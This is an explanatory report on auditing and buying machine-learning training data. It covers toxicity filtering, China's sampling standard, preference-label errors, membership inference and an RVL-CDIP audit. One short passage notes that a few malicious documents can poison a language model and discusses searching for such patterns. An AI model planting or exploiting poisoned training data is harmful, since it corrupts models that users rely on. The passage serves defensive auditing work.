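These results support the objection that filtering removes useful text along with the harmful, and removes more from people who are already underrepresented in the data. Small languages face the same trade-off. When Kreutzer and colleagues ran a stronger language filter over their worst translation corpora, the typical share of correct text rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but the filter discarded 77.5% of the correct lines. The Lingala corpus went from 8% to 80% correct but shrank from about 22,000 sentences to 3,000, probably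 too few to build anything with.

Another objection to filtering is that a model trained without toxic text may be worse at recognising it. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) cites an experiment in which removing toxic pages from pretraining data had this effect. A developer might also argue that a model with a clear internal representation of toxicity is easier to train later not to produce toxic text.

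Classifiers as well as word lists can remove mentions of some groups more often than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters over samples of web text and counted how many mentions of well-known people each one removed. The word list used for C4 removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Perspective, a toxicity classifier, removed between 0.11% and 0.13% of the mentions of every group. Defenders of filtering can cite this difference to argue that crude filters cause most of the unevenness, but Perspective's result is limited evidence because it flagged only 459 sentences. Another classifier flagged 2,649 and removed mentions of Western women at three times the rate for Western men.

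Another reply is that developers needn't delete the toxic text they find. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, the team behind Meta's Llama 3 models detected toxic text, left it in and used the information later. This addresses the worry about recognising abuse, although the model still learns from the abuse in the meantime.

Filters for quality don't avoid the problem either. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained one to select pages resembling Wikipedia. It removed about 15% of all sentences but kept about nine in ten of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. So a team that wants less toxic text has to filter for toxicity directly. The choice of filter matters, because only 35.8% of the sentences flagged by one common classifier were also flagged by another.

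Mistaken deletions do more harm when little similar text is left. Losing a few harmless pages in a hundred hardly matters for mainstream English but matters a good deal for Lingala or African American English. Developers could set looser thresholds for groups with little text and have people read a sample of the rejected pages from each. Dodge and colleagues go further and recommend against filtering with word lists at all.

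### China's standard as a sampling plan

China has turned this kind of checking into a procedure with numbers. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), covers generative AI services offered to the public and took effect in November 2025. For training data, the steps are:

1. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or a data supplier, check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", don't collect it.
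2. After collecting, sample again and drop any source above the same limit.
3. Filter all the data with keyword lists, classifiers or manual checks.
4. For each type of data (text, images, audio and video), have people check at least 4,000 random items. At least 96% must pass.
5. Run software over at least 10% of each type. At least 98% must pass.

The limit for each source is in the standard's main text. The last two steps come from an appendix of reference methods for assessors.

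"Illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 kinds of content, including incitement to subvert the state, pornography, discrimination and infringement of copyright or privacy. Most of the faults described in this section are not on that list, so a corpus could be full of fluent but worthless text, or of Twi text labelled as Hawaiian, and still pass.

The fourth step is acceptance sampling, a method from factory inspection in which inspectors pass or reject a whole batch on the strength of a random sample. A corpus passes if at most 160 of the 4,000 items are bad. If p is the true share of bad items, the probability of passing is

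P(pass) = Σ C(4000, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(4000 − k), summed over k = 0 to 160

where C(4000, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 4,000. The table compares this with a sample of 100, of which at most four may be bad:

| True share of bad items | Passes with 4,000 items | Passes with 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | over 99.9% | 82% |
| 3.5% | 96% | 73% |
| 4% | 52% | 63% |
| 4.5% | 7% | 53% |
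| 5% | 0.2% | 44% |

If an audit samples 4,000 items and allows 4% of them to be bad, a corpus with exactly 4% bad items passes about half the time, and one with 5% almost never does. A developer who wants to pass reliably has to get the true share down to about 3.5%. Redrawing the sample after a failure would defeat the test, because a corpus with 4% bad items would pass at least one of two draws 77% of the time. The size of the corpus hardly matters, so 4,000 items work as well for a billion documents as for a million.

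The 5% limit for each source is weaker because the standard sets no sample size for it. If a developer checks 100 items per source, a source with 8% bad items has an 18% chance of passing. With thousands of sources, many such mistakes will occur.

The automatic check examines 100 million documents, so it has almost no sampling error, but every mistake in its keyword lists or classifiers affects the result. If the developer has already filtered the corpus with the same software, the check will find almost nothing, and the 98% is nearly guaranteed.

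### Documents too rare to sample

Neither check can deal with a fault that is both rare and serious. Suppose 250 harmful documents sit among a billion. A random sample of 4,000 would have a 99.9% chance of missing all of them. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, auditors would have to read about 12 million documents, which would take a century of working time at a minute each. A tenth of the corpus would contain about 25 of the harmful documents, but even if software checked that tenth and flagged every one, the pass rate would round to 100%.

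Researchers reported in 2025 that a small, roughly fixed number of malicious documents can affect a model, however large the rest of its training data. To find such documents, a developer needs to search for specific patterns, such as an odd phrase that recurs on unrelated sites, and check every match, however rare matches are. This method finds only patterns that someone has thought to look for.

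### Instruction and preference data

People can read a useful share of a fine-tuning set, but a single example may take far longer to check than a web page. *QUEST* (2026) describes AI agents trained on synthetic research tasks. Each task comes with a tree of grading criteria, and many also have a program that applies them. *QUEST* audited 200 random tasks from the final training set by hand, and between 96% and 99% passed each check of the questions, tasks and criteria. Some tasks took more than an hour to check. At an hour each, the 4,000 items in China's standard would take one person about two working years.

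One failure in a sample of 100 tasks is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%. The makers also compared 110 of the programs' verdicts with human ones and found two errors, both cases where the program had accepted a wrong answer. Such errors are more worrying than rejections of correct answers, because they can let wrong answers into the training data as good examples.

Developers steer models with preference data, which consists of pairs of answers and a record of which one a person preferred. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), which describes itself as the first external audit of such a dataset, examined the widely used Helpful and Harmless set that Anthropic released in 2022. It points out that lessons from other audits may not carry over, because these datasets contain harmful text on purpose. A toxicity filter would remove the examples that teach a model what to avoid.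 The auditor instead has to check whether people marked the better answer in each pair.

*RLTHF* (2025) offers indirect evidence about label errors in preference data. A model trained on all the human preferences in the Helpful and Harmless set disagreed with 25% of them. A chat model trained on the set with those labels reversed beat a baseline 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for one trained on the original labels. On a set of preferences about summaries, reversing 20% of the labels raised the win rate only from 59.4% to 60.2%. The reversals seem to have corrected more labels than they spoiled, but 25% isn't an error rate, because some of those pairs were probably matters of taste.

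Outsiders can seldom check whether annotators followed their instructions. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave, but that nobody outside the company knows exactly how the specification guides the collection of preference data.

### What outsiders can infer from a finished model

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders may have only the finished model to work with. A model tends to assign higher probabilities to the words of a text it was trained on than to those of a similar text it has never seen. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, use this to test whether particular documents were in the training data:

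1. Split each document into chunks and ask the model how probable it finds each word.
2. Turn the probabilities into one score per chunk. A formula fitted on documents known to have been in or out of the training data does this.
3. Compare each chunk with chunks from documents known to be absent. The chunk's p-value is roughly the share of those chunks that score at least as high.
4. Average cot(π × p) over the document's chunks. A p-value of 0.5 contributes 0 and one of 0.001 contributes 318, so a single telling passage can decide the score.
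5. Compare the document's score with those of other documents known to be absent, which gives a p-value for the whole document.

One test of the method used scientific papers and Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose training data is public. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of papers outside the training data, the method identified 15.6% of the papers in it. A simple measure of how well the model predicted the text identified 4.2%.

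The method is too weak to justify accusing anyone over a single paper. If a publisher tested 1,000 papers, 100 of which were in the training data, the method would flag about 16 of those 100 and nine of the other 900, so more than a third of the accusations would be false. Niu and colleagues therefore add a standard correction that limits the expected share of false accusations to 10%, but it also makes the list of flagged papers much shorter.

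A whole collection is easier to test than a single document, because weak evidence from many documents can be combined. The framework compares the distribution of scores in the collection with the distribution among documents known to be absent from the training data. When 50 of the 100 papers in a collection had been in the training data, this test detected a difference essentially every time, although the corrected list included fewer than 10% of those 50 papers. A publisher could therefore have good evidence that a developer used its archive without being able to identify most of the articles used.

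Fine-tuning leaves clearer traces, perhaps because developers pass over the same examples several times. After a small Llama model was fine-tuned with two passes over 89,732 medical questions and answers, 53% of the records could be identified as training data at the 1% threshold. In collections where half the records had been used, the corrected list included about three quarters of the used ones. This should worry any hospital that fine-tunes a model on patients' records and lets outsiders query its word probabilities.

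The method can only test texts that the outsider already has. It can't estimate how much of a model's training data was Slovak spam or how little was African American English. Its results also depend heavily on the comparison documents. When Niu and colleagues put more long answers into the comparison set for the medical records, the share of false accusations rose above the promised 10% in collections where few records had been used. Articles published after a model's release can't be in its training data, but they also describe newer events, which alone may make them harder for the model to predict.

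## One dataset audited in full: 400,000 scanned documents

Most of the audits so far measured one fault at a time. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, measured several faults in one dataset, repaired them together and retrained 13 models on the repaired data. RVL-CDIP holds 400,000 scanned pages, 25,000 in each of 16 categories such as letter, memo, invoice and résumé. Researchers use it to train and compare programs that sort documents by type. Of 34 papers that report results on it, 23 used no other dataset to test document sorting. The best reported accuracy is 98.8%.

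### Pages from a lawsuit

The pages come from the files of American tobacco companies. The companies settled a lawsuit with Minnesota in 1998 and had to place millions of documents from the case in depositories open to the public, according to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), whose library hosts the archive. UCSF's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists consumer letters, department memos, advertisements and newspaper clippings among the files.

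Harley, Ufkes and Derpanis (2015) built the dataset from about seven million of these documents for *Evaluation of Deep Convolutional Nets for Document Image Classification and Retrieval*. They used existing tags to draw 25,000 documents at random for each category, and warned that many documents had "missing or erroneous tags". If a page had several tags, they kept one category. They used 320,000 pages for training, 40,000 for validation and 40,000 for testing.

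It isn't clear who wrote the tags. Larson and Leach think library staff did, but *Legacy Tobacco Documents Library*, a guide for history teachers, attributes the archive's index records to the tobacco companies. CDC's *About the 4B Index* likewise describes the index to the Minnesota documents as a compilation of the companies' own indexes. Either way, nobody wrote the tags for machine learning or published a definition of the categories.

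Larson and Leach trace each fault to this history:

| Fault | Origin | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Tags written for an archive index, without definitions | 10.5% of all pages |
| Near-duplicates | Offices reused forms, and repeated scanning captured some pages twice | 35.2% of test pages have one in the training set |
| Identification codes | The parties to the lawsuit stamped numbers on the pages | 92% of a sample of 11,200 pages |
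| Narrow range | One industry, on paper, before 2006 | Image-only models lose 16 to 28 points on other documents |
| Personal data | The companies had to hand over internal files | 15,956 pages |

### Checking every label

The auditors had to define the categories before they could judge whether a label was wrong. They read 1,000 training pages from each category and wrote criteria based on them. Scanned cheques, for example, made up 8.8% of the "budget" pages and 3.8% of the "invoice" pages, so the auditors assigned cheques to "budget".

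Seven volunteer undergraduates then compared all 400,000 pages with the criteria, marking each label as right, wrong or unsure. The project lead re-examined every label marked wrong or unsure and a sample of the rest. On 1,500 pages that several people judged, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.74.

About 5.2% of the pages fitted none of the 16 categories, 3.8% belonged in a different category from the one assigned, and 1.5% fitted more than one. The total error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Many of the errors were systematic. Of the 3,878 letters that received a new label, 84% became memos.

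These rates depend on criteria that the auditors wrote themselves, and Larson and Leach accept that another team would draw some boundaries differently, especially between letters and memos. Their own group's estimates have varied. Larson, Lim and Leach (2023) estimated 8.1% in *On Evaluation of Document Classification with RVL-CDIP*, plus 1.7% of pages with several valid labels, and Larson, Nagy and colleagues (2026) estimated 12% in *Revising RVL-CDIP*. Some labels are wrong by any definition, though, such as "advertisement" on 375 of the 494 placeholder pages with the words "image not available".

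A model can only score high on this test set by reproducing some of its label errors. A model with 98.8% accuracy disagrees with the labels on 480 of the 40,000 test pages. The reviewers counted 4,317 test labels as errors, so the model must have reproduced at least 3,837 of them.

### Why confident learning missed most of the errors

Larson and Leach used 11 models to apply confident learning to the test pages. This method flags labels that a trained model contradicts. The reviewers had found 11.8% of the test labels wrong or doubtful. Depending on the model, confident learning estimated an error rate of 2.0% to 6.0% and flagged only 10.5% to 22.8% of the bad labels.

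The method failed because the models had learned the label errors. On the 1,166 test pages that the reviewers moved to another category, LayoutLMv3, which reads a page's text, layout and image, predicted the old label 75.8% of the time and the corrected one 15.7% of the time. It was the most accurate of the 11 models on the original labels, and it caught the fewest errors.

The 54 placeholder pages in the test set are an extreme case. Of these, 43 are labeled "advertisement" and 11 have other labels. All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54. An auditor who trusted these models would leave the 43 labels alone and change the other 11 to "advertisement".

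The method did little better on pages that had a right category, where it caught 11.1% to 26.1% of the errors. Its poor performance is therefore only slightly explained by the pages that fit no category, for which it can't name a right one. It is still useful for choosing pages to review, because between 40% and 57% of its flags were correct. A reviewer would find a bad label on about every second flagged page, compared with one in eight or nine pages checked in random order. Its estimate of the overall error rate was far too low to rely on.

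### Near-duplicates on both sides of the split

When test examples or close copies of them are also in the training data, the test partly measures memory. This is called leakage. Larson and Leach count two pages as near-duplicates if they are scans of the same page, or if they share a template with different details filled in, such as two orders on one purchase form. Perceptual hashes miss many such pairs, because scanner noise and filled-in fields both change the fingerprint. Larson and Leach used a slower procedure:

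1. Compute an embedding of every page, and find the ten training pages most similar to each test page.
2. Match small distinctive points, such as corners of letters and lines, between the two images. Require at least 100 matches.
3. Compare the two pages' text. Require a similarity of at least 0.2, where 1 means identical.

They set these thresholds using 1,472 pairs they had judged by hand. Every pair the procedure accepted was a real match, but it found only 82.9% of the real matches, so the true duplication rate is probably somewhat above the measured 35.2%. The measured rate was 82.2% for product specifications, which follow standard forms, and 2.0% for file folders.

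The validation set had almost the same rate, 35.4%, so the duplicates must be spread throughout the dataset, and a new random split would leak about as much. The remedy is to find each group of near-duplicates and either remove the extra copies or keep the whole group on one side of the split.

Models trained on the original data were 1.8 to 4.2 points less accurate on the test pages with no near-duplicate in the training set. Those pages might be harder, so Larson and Leach also tested models that had never trained on the dataset and were given only the category names. Six of these scored between 0.6 points lower and 1.4 points higher on the same pages than on the full test set. Four language models ranged from 2.6 points lower to 0.3 higher. Most of the trained models' drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from having seen near-duplicates of the other test pages during training.

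Whether a shared template is a fault depends on the intended use. A company that wants to sort invoices from its regular suppliers will keep receiving the same templates, so a test set that includes them is fair. If the company sells the product to others, the same test set would overstate its accuracy.

### Codes that give away the category

Pages with neighbouring identification codes tend to be of the same type, perhaps because the companies filed similar documents together and numbered them in order. On handwritten pages, 99.9% of the codes begin with 5.

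Larson and Leach trained a classifier on the codes alone. Using only the position, size and number of the stamps, it reached 42.0% accuracy, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 69.2% when they added the codes' length, format, first characters, legibility and nearest neighbours in the numbering. The original file names, which repeat the codes, gave 68.8% without any image. Part of this accuracy comes from near-duplicates that were numbered close together.

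The 69% measures how much a model could exploit the codes, but ordinary models rely on them much less. When Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages, seven image models lost 3.1 to 4.8 points and two text models lost 1.4 and 1.8. Among public models, Donut lost 11 points and DocXClassifier lost 0.9. These figures may understate how much the models rely on the codes, because erasing a code leaves a white rectangle that still shows where it was.

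### Documents from elsewhere

The auditors collected 1,002 other documents from a public repository and web searches to see how the models handled them. Most were created digitally after 2006, and they covered 12 of the 16 categories. Seven image models scored 61% to 71% on the new documents, down from 89% to 93% on the original test set. Two text models lost only 3.7 and 5.7 points, probably because wording changes less than the look of a page.

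SigLIP 2, a general image model that was never trained on RVL-CDIP, scored 54.0% on the original test set and 93.1% on the new documents. The new documents were probably easier to classify, because the auditors included only clear examples of each category. That makes it more striking that the image models trained on RVL-CDIP were less accurate on them.

### Personal data

The 15,956 pages with sensitive personal data include 2,342 Social Security numbers and 12,800 dates of birth. Four automatic detectors missed between 3% and 30% of the pages with Social Security numbers, and none could recognise a place of birth or tell a home address from a business one. Nine people therefore marked the data by hand, and a program replaced most of it with invented details in the same format. In a test on 445 résumés, the replacement changed none of a model's predictions. The original dataset can still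 be downloaded, so the replacement protects people only if users switch to the new version.

### Repairing the faults together

Larson and Leach corrected the labels, or removed pages with no single right label, in both the training and test data. They also erased the codes from both. They removed near-duplicates only from the test set. The table shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, for three of the 13 retrained models:

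| Model | Input | Original accuracy | Labels | Codes | Near-duplicates | Sum | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Page image | 90.9% | +3.5 | −0.7 | −3.2 | −0.4 | +1.3 |
| BERT | Text | 92.3% | +3.3 | −0.9 | −3.0 | −0.6 | +1.1 |
| LayoutLM | Text and its position | 93.4% | +3.3 | −0.8 | −2.4 | +0.1 | +1.8 |

Part of the gain seen with the corrected labels comes from an easier test, because the auditors dropped 3,553 doubtful test pages. On identical test pages with corrected labels, models trained on the corrected data scored 2.2 to 2.8 points higher than models trained on the original data.

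For all 13 models, the three repairs together gave a result 1.2 to 1.8 points better than the sum of the separate effects, so the faults were not independent. Two links between them account for most of the difference:

- Test pages without a near-duplicate had more bad labels (13.1%) than pages with one (9.4%). Removing the near-duplicates therefore also left a test set with worse labels, which lowered the scores further.
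- Image models used the codes mainly to reproduce doubtful labels. Erasing the codes cost them 11.6 to 18.3 points on the 3,553 doubtful pages and 2.2 to 3.6 points on the others.

Larson and Leach found the first link, between label errors and duplication, only when they compared individual pages. The two are almost uncorrelated across the 16 categories (r = −0.03), so a comparison of category averages would have missed the link.

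The corrected labels helped most on documents from outside the dataset, where the seven image models gained 10.0 to 15.7 points. LayoutLMv3 rose from 83.7% to 97.2%, almost entirely because it learned to recognise handwritten pages, which make up 176 of the 1,002 documents. The team that corrected the labels also labelled these documents, using the same criteria, so the gain may partly reflect the models' agreement with that team's conventions. When every category counts equally, the gains across the 13 models are 1.6 to 9.6 points.

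A text model's score also depends on the software used to extract text from the scans, and none of these repairs changes that. RVL-CDIP contains only images, so anyone who trains a text model has to extract the text first. Models trained on text from Amazon's Textract scored 4.1 to 8.3 points higher than identical models trained on text from Tesseract, a free program.

### What a cheaper audit would have caught

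The label review took the seven annotators about two years, and Larson and Leach doubt that anyone could routinely repeat it for other benchmarks. The 2023 audit by Larson and colleagues suggests how much a smaller effort can find. They checked 16,000 test pages and found an overall label error rate within about two percentage points of the later figure. They also judged 1,086 pairs of similar pages by hand. Half of all test pages had a similarity score above 0.958 to some training page, and 64.1% of the judged pairs above that score were near-duplicates, so at least 0.5 × 64.1% = 32% of test pages had a near-duplicate in the training data. The much more elaborate procedure later found 35.2%.

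The sample put the error rate for letters at 16.9%, but the full review found that 30.7% of the test letters had wrong or doubtful labels. With 1,000 letters in the sample, chance explains a gap of only two or three percentage points. Most of the difference is in letters that fitted no category, which suggests that the reviewers' judgement changed as they saw more pages. The full review also produced 15,366 corrected labels, which a sample can't supply.

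Some of the warning signs could have been found with little effort. Predicting the category from the file names takes no labelling and would have exposed the problem with the codes. The archive's search page, hosted by UCSF, has an option to "Hide Possible Duplicates", which suggests that the archive may contain duplicates.

The error rates in RVL-CDIP, a benchmark, are little guide to those in any other dataset. Larson and Leach regard their general lessons, such as the idea that a dataset's origin predicts its faults, as hypotheses supported by one case. The checks apply to any labelled training data. The hospital group could write down what counts as "malignant" before anyone re-examines a diagnosis, and keep all photographs of one patient on the same side of the split. It could also try to predict the diagnoses from the file names alone. If one clinic numbers its surgical patients separately,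 the file names may reveal many of the cancers.

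## What better data costs and what it buys

An audit can find more faults than a dataset's owners can afford to fix. The hospital group might find doubtful diagnoses, no phone photographs and no older patients with darker skin, and fixing each fault would require a different purchase. To choose between these purchases, the group needs to know which part of the model's error each would reduce.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a model's error on any group of people into three parts:

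- Variance is error that depends on which examples happened to be in the training set. A model trained on another random draw would get different cases wrong.
- Bias is error that comes from a model too simple to express the right rule. It is unrelated to sampling bias.
- Noise is error that even the best possible model would make with the information it has. If two lesions look identical in a photograph and only one is a cancer, no model can get both right.

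More examples reduce variance, and a more flexible model reduces bias, but neither reduces noise. To reduce noise, the team has to record something new about each case, such as whether the lesion has grown, or correct random mistakes in the labels, which act as noise because no model can predict them.

Suppose 90% of lesions with a certain look are benign, so the best answer for them is "benign" and the noise is 10%. The hospital group trains ten models on ten random samples of its data. Seven classify such a lesion as benign and three as malignant, so the variance is 30%. The bias is zero because the majority gives the best answer. The expected error is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 90% = 34%. This is less than the sum of the noise and the variance, 40%, because a model that doesn't give the best answer is sometimes right by chance. Chen and colleagues' formula uses weights to correct for this. If seven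 of the ten models had classified the lesion as malignant, the problem would be bias, and more photographs of the same kind might only make the models give the wrong answer more consistently.

### Estimating the parts for each group

Variance is the easiest part to estimate. The team trains the model on many random resamples of the data and counts, within each group, how often a model's answer differs from the majority answer.

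Noise is harder to estimate, because nobody has the best possible model to compare with. One approach predicts each case's outcome from those of its nearest neighbours in the data. With enough data and two possible outcomes, the error from using only the nearest neighbour lies between the noise and twice the noise. Bias is then roughly the remaining error. A team can also compare two models on the same group, since the noise in the data is the same for both.

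Chen and colleagues tried this on models that predict high incomes from the Adult census data. They estimated the noise at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women with the nearest-neighbour method. Another method gave at most 4% for men, which contradicts the first estimate, so the absolute figures are not reliable. All three methods gave men the higher upper limit, which is consistent with the models' higher error on men.

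More records would close only part of the gap in error rates between men and women. The model missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men, and Chen and colleagues estimated that unlimited data would reduce this six-point difference to about four. The model wrongly predicted high incomes for 11.1% of low-earning men and 3.3% of low-earning women, a difference of about eight points that unlimited data would leave unchanged.

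To find out what else to record, they looked for groups where the gap between women and men was widest. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. More detailed job categories might therefore help more than extra records.

The result for book reviews was the opposite. When a model predicted ratings from the text of a review, its squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men, and the estimates suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented sex could remove the gap. In a third test, on the notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients, the model did best on Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data. A small group doesn't always have a high error, so a team that pays for more examples of every small group may waste some of its money.

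The usual alternative to collecting more data is to constrain the model to have equal error rates across groups. Chen and colleagues proved that when noise differs between groups, a model can reach equal error only by doing worse than the best possible model on at least one group. They consider this hard to justify in medicine when a hospital could collect more data instead. However, their method assumes the labels are correct. If a team used health spending as the label for health need, better estimates of variance and noise would only help it predict spending.

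### Learning curves

A learning curve is a model's error plotted against the number of training examples, n. For many kinds of model it roughly follows

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as the data grow and mostly reflects variance. The floor, δ, is the bias and noise that remain however many examples the team buys. Chen and colleagues fit a separate curve to each group using only that group's count, whereas Rolf and colleagues' formula also includes the total count.

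Suppose the hospital group's model misdiagnoses 20% of lesions after training on 1,000 photographs and 14% after training on 4,000. If there is no floor, then

β = ln(20/14) / ln(4,000/1,000) = 0.257

and the number of photographs needed for an error of 10% is

4,000 × (14/10)^(1/0.257) ≈ 14,800

Each doubling of the data cuts the error by about 16% of its current value, so each percentage point of improvement takes more photographs than the last. Increasing the group's training photographs from 8,000 to 14,800 would cut the error from 11.7% to 10%. Cutting it to 8% would take another 20,400.

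The assumption about the floor matters a great deal. Two measurements can't determine three unknowns, so the same two points fit any of these curves:

| Floor | Photographs needed for 10% error | Predicted error at 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14,800 | 11.7% |
| 5% | 19,700 | 12.0% |
| 8% | 36,000 | 12.2% |
| 10% | No number is enough | 12.5% |

Training on all 8,000 photographs would give a third point, but it would hardly help. With 2,000 test photographs, the standard error of a measured error rate near 12% is 0.7 points, almost as large as the whole range in the last column. To distinguish a floor of 8% from no floor, the group would need roughly 17,000 test photographs, more than it has altogether. A cheaper way to get a clue about the floor is to ask specialists to diagnose a sample from the photographs alone and compare their answers with the laboratory's. If the specialists are wrong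 on 8%, a team should be wary of a plan that needs a 5% error rate, although a model may pick up signs that specialists miss.

Errors in the measurements also affect the estimate. The curve with no floor would reach 10% error at about 9,300 photographs if the true error at 4,000 were 13%, and at about 28,200 if it were 15%.

Learning curves can also show when to stop collecting data. *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (2021) fits separate curves to separate phases of collection. It proposes re-estimating the curve as data arrive and stopping once more data would add too little. The reasons for stopping are legal as well as financial, since European data-protection law allows organisations to process only the personal data they need, a limit that covers patients' photographs.

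### How much to buy when the curve is uncertain

A team that buys exactly what a fitted curve implies will often fall short. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*, treat the decision as a purchase under uncertainty. Their method needs a target score, a price per example, a number of rounds in which the team can buy, and a penalty, which is what the team loses if it never reaches the target. It works like this:

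1. Train the model on increasing portions of the current data and record its score each time.
2. Resample those measurements at random many times and fit a curve to each resample. Each curve gives its own estimate of how many examples the target requires.
3. Smooth these estimates into F(q), the probability that q examples will be enough.
4. Choose the q with the lowest expected cost.
5. Buy the examples, retrain, and start again if the model still misses the target and a round remains.

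For a single round, with q₀ examples already in hand, a price c and a penalty P, the expected cost is

c × (q − q₀) + P × (1 − F(q))

With several rounds, the formula counts later purchases only in the cases where the earlier ones fall short.

Suppose that a new photograph with its diagnosis costs the hospital group $10, and that the fitted curves give the probabilities below. The last three columns show the expected cost for three different penalties:

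| Total photographs | Chance of being enough | Cost of new photographs | Penalty $100,000 | Penalty $200,000 | Penalty $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0% | $0 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 12,000 | 30% | $40,000 | $110,000 | $180,000 | $740,000 |
| 15,000 | 50% | $70,000 | $120,000 | $170,000 | $570,000 |
| 20,000 | 80% | $120,000 | $140,000 | $160,000 | $320,000 |
| 30,000 | 95% | $220,000 | $225,000 | $230,000 | $270,000 |

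The group should buy nothing under the smallest penalty, go up to 20,000 photographs under the middle one, and go up to 30,000 under the largest. Stopping at 15,000, the middle estimate, is never the cheapest choice and fails half the time.

Mahmood and colleagues tested the method in simulations based on six image datasets. On ImageNet with one round of buying, a team that followed a single fitted curve missed the target in 99% of runs, and the new method missed it in 37%. With five rounds, the figures were 56% and 2%. In its successful runs, the method spent 49% more than the minimum with one round and 10% more with five. On a street-scene dataset, it cut the one-round failure rate from 77% to 12% but spent about three times the minimum.

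The simulations were easier than real projects in one respect, because every target was a score that a model trained on the full dataset could reach. In a real project, the target may be out of reach however much data is bought. The simulations also set the penalty for missing the target at a million to a hundred million times the price of an image, which makes buying too much data look sensible.

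The method is less dependable when a team buys two kinds of data at different prices, as the hospital group would if it paid more for hard-to-find patients. In one test with a single round, its spending averaged about 43 times the minimum, even after Mahmood and colleagues discarded the most extreme 1% of results. They expect teams to ignore plans that are obviously unaffordable.

### A second label or a new example

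A team can also spend its money on the examples it already has. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, worked out when a further label on an old example is worth more than a new example with one label. If each annotator is right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

| Accuracy of each annotator | One label | Vote of three | Vote of five |
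|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 70% | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 80% | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

The cost of better data depends on the price of an unlabelled example as well as the price of a label. If a photograph costs $6 and a label $2, a photograph with one label costs $8 and one with five labels costs $16. With $16,000, a team whose annotators are right 70% of the time could buy 2,000 photographs with 70% of the labels right, or 1,000 with 84% right by majority vote.

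Sheng and colleagues compared these options on 12 public datasets by flipping labels at random and training decision trees on the noisy data. With annotators who were right 60% of the time and the same three-to-one price ratio, five labels per example gave higher accuracy for the same money on 11 datasets and tied on the other. The advantage grew as unlabelled examples became more expensive.

Relabelling existing examples can be more useful than labelling new ones, even when unlabelled examples are free. On a dataset of mushrooms, with annotators who were right 60% of the time, adding more labels to 100 examples worked better than labelling new ones. With annotators who were right 80% of the time and only 50 examples, labelling new ones worked better, because a model with so little data could still learn a lot from each new example.

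Choosing which examples to relabel helped further. When every example started with three labels, average accuracy was 73.7% if the extra labels went to each example in turn, and 79.5% if they went to examples whose existing labels and predictions from a trained model were both uncertain.

One good annotator can be more accurate than a majority vote. If three people are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 78.8% of the time, slightly less often than the best of them alone.

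These results probably overstate the benefit of relabelling, because the simulated mistakes were independent and equally likely on every example, whereas doctors at the same clinics may make the same mistake. Relabelling also can't fill gaps in coverage, such as a lack of older patients with darker skin, because it adds no new patients.

### What some datasets have cost

Simple labels are cheap. Labelling 70,898 images for *Wake Vision* (2024), an image dataset for small, low-power devices, cost about $7,000, or 10 cents an image. Each image received about three labels, at 3.3 cents a label.

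Expert labels cost more because experts earn more and usually take longer. ImageNet's expert checkers took 67 seconds per photograph. At that speed, a dermatologist paid $150 an hour would cost about $2.80 per diagnosis, and a second opinion on all 10,000 of the hospital group's photographs would cost about $28,000. A tissue sample would cost far more, and the group can't take one from a lesion that has healed. Mahmood and colleagues give medical images as an example where underestimating how much data is needed is expensive, because another round of collection takes up clinicians' time.

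Photographs of people who have agreed to their use are also expensive. Sony AI's FHIBE, a set of 10,318 such images that Xiang and colleagues describe, is one of the few such datasets with published costs. Its makers bought 28,703 images from three suppliers for nearly $308,500, or $10.75 each, but kept only about a third, so they paid about $30 for each image in the dataset. They spent roughly another $450,000 on quality checks, legal services and a data platform, which brings the total to about $74 an image. That excludes the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on it, at least part-time, over two to three years. GeoDE, a set of 61,940 images that don't feature people, cost $1.08 an image, also excluding researchers' time.

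Most of the rejected images had one of three faults. The team dropped 6,868 for poor quality or not meeting the specifications, 5,855 for problems with consent or copyright forms, and 3,848 for signs that the sender might not be the person in the picture.

Xiang and colleagues suspect that their own standards encouraged the fraud. They required suppliers to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to the people pictured was 12 times that. Suppliers also offered more for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, so cheats could gain the most by posing as members of those groups. The rejected images did more often show older people. The hospital group would face the same risk if it paid extra to recruit rare patients through an outside supplier, but much less risk if its own doctors took the pictures.

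The money also did not produce the planned mix of people. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) states that the specification called for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but that older people are under-represented in the result. The $74 is the price of a test image, because the terms of use forbid training on the images except for methods that detect or reduce bias.

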